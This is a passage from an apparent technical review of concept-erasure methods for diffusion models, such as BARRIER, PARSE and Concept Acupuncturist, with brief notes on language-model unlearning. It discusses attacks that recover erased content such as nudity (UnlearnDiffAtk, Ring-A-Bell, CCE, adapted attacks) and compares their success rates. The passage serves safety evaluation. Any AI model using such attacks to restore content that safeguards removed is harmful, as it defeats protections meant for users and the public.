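The same trade-off appears in methods that don't train against attacks. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) tests whether models can still reach forgotten facts through several steps of reasoning or after recovery attacks, and finds no method that does well on forgetting, robustness and utility together. On Llama-3.1-8B, PALU scored 93.0% for forgetting and 87.1% for robustness, but the model's performance on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, fell by half. *Not Every Change Is Necessary* (2026) similarly finds that methods that edit parameters or intervene in a model's internal representations are generally more robust, but often greatly reduce its general capability.

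A standard language model has no separate component that reads the prompt, so the closest equivalent to choosing between the text encoder and the denoiser is choosing which layer to perturb. Yuan and colleagues got the best results from layers near the input, although perturbing the input embeddings didn't work. Li and colleagues found that layer 10 worked best and the first few layers were ineffective. Both groups found little benefit in perturbing the deepest layers, which leave few later computations for the perturbation to affect.

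The erasure target also differs for language models. An image model has to generate something in place of the erased concept, whereas a language model can output "I don't know", which is fluent, easy to recognise and often appropriate. The risk is that it starts giving this response to questions it should still be able to answer. Developers can't detect this failure with FID or CLIP score.

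## Comparing with robust erasure that uses no adversarial training

Some methods make an erased concept hard to recover without adversarial training. If they damage unrelated images as much as adversarial training does, the damage may come from robust erasure in general. BARRIER, the method of Miksa and colleagues, is the most useful comparison because its results appear alongside those of AdvUnlearn and STEREO.

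### BARRIER's bounded activation regions

BARRIER trains selected layers of the denoiser to treat "a photo of a nude person" like "a photo of a person wearing clothes". It adds a penalty that limits how much each layer's response to other inputs can change.

Before training, the developer records the activations that images of the concept produce at the layer and finds the few directions in which they vary most. Let $\mu$ be their mean, $z_f$ an activation's position along those directions, and $z_r$ its position along all the others. If training changes the layer's weights by $\Delta W$ and its bias by $\Delta b$, the output changes by

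$$(\Delta W\mu+\Delta b)+\Delta W_f\,z_f+\Delta W_r\,z_r$$

where $\Delta W_f$ and $\Delta W_r$ are the parts of the weight change that act on $z_f$ and $z_r$. BARRIER penalises the first and third terms everywhere. For the middle term, it draws a box around the central 90% of the concept's activations along each direction and penalises changes only in two neighbouring boxes. Interval arithmetic gives the smallest and largest change possible within each neighbouring box, and the penalty is the sum of their squares. UCE protects a list of chosen prompts, whereas this penalty covers every activation in the two boxes, including those that no training prompt produced.

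The protection also limits erasure, because a linear layer can't change freely inside the box and stay fixed outside it. Suppose that, along one direction, the concept's activations lie between −1 and 1 and all activations lie between −3 and 3. A weight change of 0.2 alters the output by 0.2 to 0.6 across the upper protected interval, so the penalty there is $0.2^2+0.6^2=0.40$. Inside the concept's interval, the output changes by at most 0.2, and at the centre it doesn't change at all. The penalty is zero only if the weights don't change, so erasure depends on making the penalty weak enough for training to override it. Miksa and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and also that their guarantee doesn't establish whether the concept is gone.

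Their nudity results on Stable Diffusion 1.4 are as follows:

| Method | No attack | UnlearnDiffAtk | Ring-A-Bell | CCE | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74.73% | 90.27% | 90.52% | 94.73% | 14.13 | 0.3133 |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.05% | 3.40% | 0.00% | 66.31% | 15.84 | 0.2927 |
| STEREO | 1.05% | 4.21% | 2.10% | 4.21% | 15.70 | 0.3023 |
| MACE | 6.31% | 41.93% | 5.26% | 66.31% | 13.42 | 0.2941 |
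| BARRIER | 3.15% | 37.89% | 16.84% | 13.68% | 16.61 | 0.3039 |

BARRIER has the worst FID in the table, although it never trains against an attack. Its CLIP score is clearly better than AdvUnlearn's but only 0.0016 above STEREO's. It therefore damages images about as much as STEREO does, while UnlearnDiffAtk succeeds against it nine times as often. (Miksa and colleagues write that both adversarially trained methods have lower attack success rates. That is wrong for AdvUnlearn under CCE, where BARRIER does far better.)

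BARRIER's results are good evidence that the damage can occur without adversarial training, but they don't show that adversarial training is harmless. When Zhang and colleagues added only the inner attack to ESD, FID rose by more than 8 points. Both results make sense if any large change to the model can harm other images and adversarial training is one way to cause such a change.

Thorough erasure on ordinary prompts doesn't seem to cause the quality loss. In the same paper's test on the 4,703 I2P prompts, GLoCE, which adds small gated modules without training them, reduced nudity detections from 743 to 8. Its FID was 13.39 and its CLIP score 0.3095, compared with 14.10 and 0.3134 for the original model. BARRIER left 17 detections and scored worse on both measures. Miksa and colleagues didn't include GLoCE in their attack test, so its good quality may come with weak robustness.

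On Flux, BARRIER reduced detections from 605 to 171, but FID rose by almost 10 points. EraseAnything, a method designed for this kind of model, left 199 detections and raised FID by only 0.43. A developer concerned only with ordinary prompts may reasonably accept the 28 extra detections to get the better FID.

Combining the two approaches would be a more direct test. BARRIER's penalty works with other erasure losses, so a developer could run it with and without adversarial prompts while keeping everything else the same. Any difference in image quality would then come from the prompts.

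### PARSE and its hidden adversarial step

PARSE, the method of Saha and colleagues, is training-free in that it edits the model with a formula instead of gradient updates. For every token in the text encoder's vocabulary, it measures how a prompt containing that token changes the denoiser's prediction. It selects the 1,000 tokens whose effect is most like the target's and keeps those that consistently produce images of the target. The tokens it keeps form the erase bank, and the rest of the vocabulary forms the retain bank.

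PARSE then edits the cross-attention values. If the columns of $R$ and $E$ are directions for the retained and erased tokens, the edit is

$$E\leftarrow\mathrm{orth}\big((I-RR^\top)E\big),\qquad P=I-EE^\top,\qquad V_{\text{edited}}=PV$$

The first step removes from the erased directions anything they share with the retained ones. $P$ then deletes what remains of the erased directions from every prompt's values.

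The formula can't work exactly as written. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, token vectors have 768 numbers and so at most 768 independent directions. The retain bank contains about 40,000 tokens, which almost certainly cover all of these directions and leave none to erase. A working version must use fewer retained directions, and anyone reproducing PARSE needs to find out how it chooses them.

After the first edit, PARSE searches for an embedding that brings the concept back. If enough of that embedding lies outside the directions already erased or retained, PARSE erases the new direction too. It repeats this up to five times. RECE and STEREO's search stage also alternate between searching for a way to defeat the current model and editing the model against what the search found. PARSE's method is therefore still adversarial, although it doesn't use gradient training of the weights.

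Much of its robustness comes from that cycle, as the nudity results show:

| Model | UnlearnDiffAtk | Ring-A-Bell | CCE | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 82.15% | 89.92% | 84.85% | 14.23 | 0.3136 |
| STEREO | 5.41% | 3.11% | 5.43% | 16.71 | 0.2987 |
| PARSE, no search | 27.00% | 20.00% | 24.00% | 14.70 | 0.3105 |
| PARSE | 5.41% | 2.70% | 3.41% | 14.24 | 0.3130 |

Taken at face value, the results show that PARSE is as robust as STEREO and that its images are almost as good as the original model's. The search also improves both quality scores. This would be the best evidence so far that training against attacks need not harm images, as long as each new edit leaves the retained directions unchanged.

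Saha and colleagues report results for five concepts (nudity, Van Gogh, Monet, garbage trucks and parachutes), and at least two of the five sets of baseline results are unreliable. For the original model and all eight competing methods in the main comparison, the Monet figures match the Van Gogh figures to the last digit wherever both tables report the same measure. The parachute and garbage truck figures match in the same way. Separate experiments on different concepts would not produce such matches.

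The paper also contradicts itself about other methods. Its main text describes TraSCE and Semantic Surgery, two methods that steer generation without changing the weights, as mostly vulnerable to adversarial attacks. But its appendix reports that UnlearnDiffAtk and CCE succeed against them only 6% to 8% of the time for nudity. If the appendix is right, several methods with no adversarial step are nearly as robust as PARSE. The ablation is also odd. Most of its attack success rates are whole percentages and the full method's are not, so they can't all be exact shares of the same set of prompts.

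It's also unclear how fair the comparison is to the competing methods, because the main text doesn't say whose code produced their results. The choice of attacks is reasonable, but PARSE's search and CCE both use textual inversion, which partly explains PARSE's low CCE rate.

PARSE does less well on a harder retention test. After it erased five of ten ImageNet classes, 66.8% of the other objects were still recognisable, compared with 51.7% for STEREO and 43.9% for AdvUnlearn. The scores for ESD, UCE and Concept Ablation match those in an earlier test by Bui and colleagues, in which the original model scored 78.0%. If the set-up is the same, PARSE loses about 11 points on objects that it should have preserved.

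### Pruning and sparse autoencoders

Some methods try to find and disable the parts of the network that produce a concept. ConceptPrune scores neurons in the denoiser's feed-forward layers by how strongly they respond to the concept, then sets the highest-scoring ones to zero. A single neuron often contributes to several unrelated concepts, so removing it can harm the others.

Xiahou, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Acupuncturist*, try to avoid this with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature represents something more specific than a neuron does. Their method compares feature activity on prompts with and without the concept, gives each feature a relevance score $s_j$, and selects the cross-attention block that contains the highest-scoring feature.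 It then changes the activation $z_j$ of each relevant feature to

$$\tilde z_j=a\,\frac{s_j}{s_{\max}}\,z_j,\qquad a<0$$

and converts the altered features back into an output for the block. Finally, it fine-tunes that one block to produce the altered output for prompts with the concept and its usual output for other prompts. The finished model doesn't need the autoencoder, so nobody can undo the erasure by removing it.

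The factor $a$ ranges from −5 to −9, depending on the concept. Setting $a=0$ would remove the feature from the block, but the setting for nudity, $a=-8$, turns an activation of 2 into −16. Like ESD, the method therefore pushes the model away from the concept instead of just removing it, which may explain why it sometimes removes the whole person from the image. Xiahou and colleagues also found that stronger suppression generally erased more but could worsen FID, so the trade-off between erasure and image quality also appears in a method with no adversarial training.

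They tested the methods on SDXL-Turbo, a faster version of SDXL, with four denoising steps per image. These are averages over nudity, Van Gogh's style, churches and parachutes:

| Method | Concept absent, ordinary prompts | FID from original model | ASR, transferred prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.52% | – | 31.06% |
| ESD | 28.16% | 37.53 | 31.28% |
| UCE | 31.70% | 25.01 | 17.85% |
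| ConceptPrune | 45.02% | 37.41 | 8.32% |
| SAeUron | 22.86% | 27.79 | 25.01% |
| Concept Acupuncturist | 69.12% | 30.52 | 12.88% |

(SAeUron also uses sparse autoencoders, but keeps them in the model during generation. FID here compares images with the original model's, on unrelated prompts, so it isn't comparable with the COCO values above.)

ConceptPrune has the lowest attack success rate but changes unrelated images more than Concept Acupuncturist does. UCE changes them least, but attacks succeed against it more often than against the other two. None of these three methods trains against attacks, yet the more robust ones still change unrelated images more. ESD doesn't fit this pattern because it changes images as much as ConceptPrune does but gains no robustness.

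The robustness figures deserve little weight because the adversarial prompts were much weaker than ordinary requests for nudity. Xiahou and colleagues used prompts made for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and ran them on SDXL-Turbo without optimising them again. Before erasure, the model produced nudity for 36.61% of these prompts, compared with 88.40% of images from ordinary nudity prompts. After ConceptPrune, the rates fell to 1.35% and 28.80%. The comparison also includes no adversarially trained method.

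Settings may matter as much as the type of method. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, Xiahou and colleagues found that SAeUron erased all nudity but had an FID of 310.46, compared with 93.57 for Concept Acupuncturist. Miksa and colleagues report an FID of 14.37 for SAeUron on COCO captions, close to the original model's 14.10. The two tests measure different things, but the size of the gap suggests that SAeUron ran at different strengths.

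### Attacks adapted to the defence

Supporters of adversarial training can reply that an attack designed for one method often fails against another, even when the concept is easy to recover. A fair test would attack BARRIER with knowledge of the layers and regions it protects, and PARSE with knowledge of the directions its edit leaves untouched.

None of the attacks in these papers' main results is adapted to the defence being tested. UnlearnDiffAtk and CCE optimise their inputs against the particular erased model, which makes the BARRIER results a much better test than Concept Acupuncturist's transferred prompts, but neither attack exploits how the defence works. The low attack success rates therefore show resistance to known attacks, and an adapted attack might succeed more often.

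Existing results give the reply some support. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* reports that push-pull anchoring, which has no adversarial step, produced nudity on 8% of prompts before UnlearnDiffAtk optimised them and on 83% afterwards. For STEREO, it reports 0% and 8%. BARRIER's rate rose less than push-pull anchoring's, from 3.15% to 37.89%. Good erasure on ordinary prompts therefore doesn't reliably predict how much an optimiser can recover.

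But the same objection applies to adversarial training. CCE's success against AdvUnlearn shows that training against one kind of attack doesn't guarantee protection from another, so adversarially trained models need adapted tests too.

### When to use each kind

Adversarial training is the better-supported choice for a hosted service built on Stable Diffusion 1.x where determined users can type any prompt, because UnlearnDiffAtk succeeds far less often against AdvUnlearn and STEREO than against BARRIER. If users can also supply their own embeddings, STEREO is preferable to AdvUnlearn. BARRIER is also an option there, but it is weaker than STEREO under all three attacks and has no clear advantage in quality.

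A method without adversarial training is usually enough to keep ordinary users from seeing the concept by accident, and it often preserves more. GLoCE and push-pull anchoring are good candidates, especially push-pull anchoring when the model must still draw close relatives of the erased concept, such as other celebrities. On SDXL and Flux, where AdvUnlearn has performed poorly, Concept Acupuncturist and EraseAnything are reasonable starting points for the same purpose. A developer who expects attacks on those models should first run an attack optimised against the erased model itself.

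PARSE is worth trying for either purpose because a failed attempt wastes little time. Building its index takes about five hours on several H100 GPUs, but the index is reusable, and each erasure then takes about 11 minutes on one H100. Because PARSE's published tables have problems, the developer should rely on new measurements, including tests with an attack that doesn't use textual inversion.
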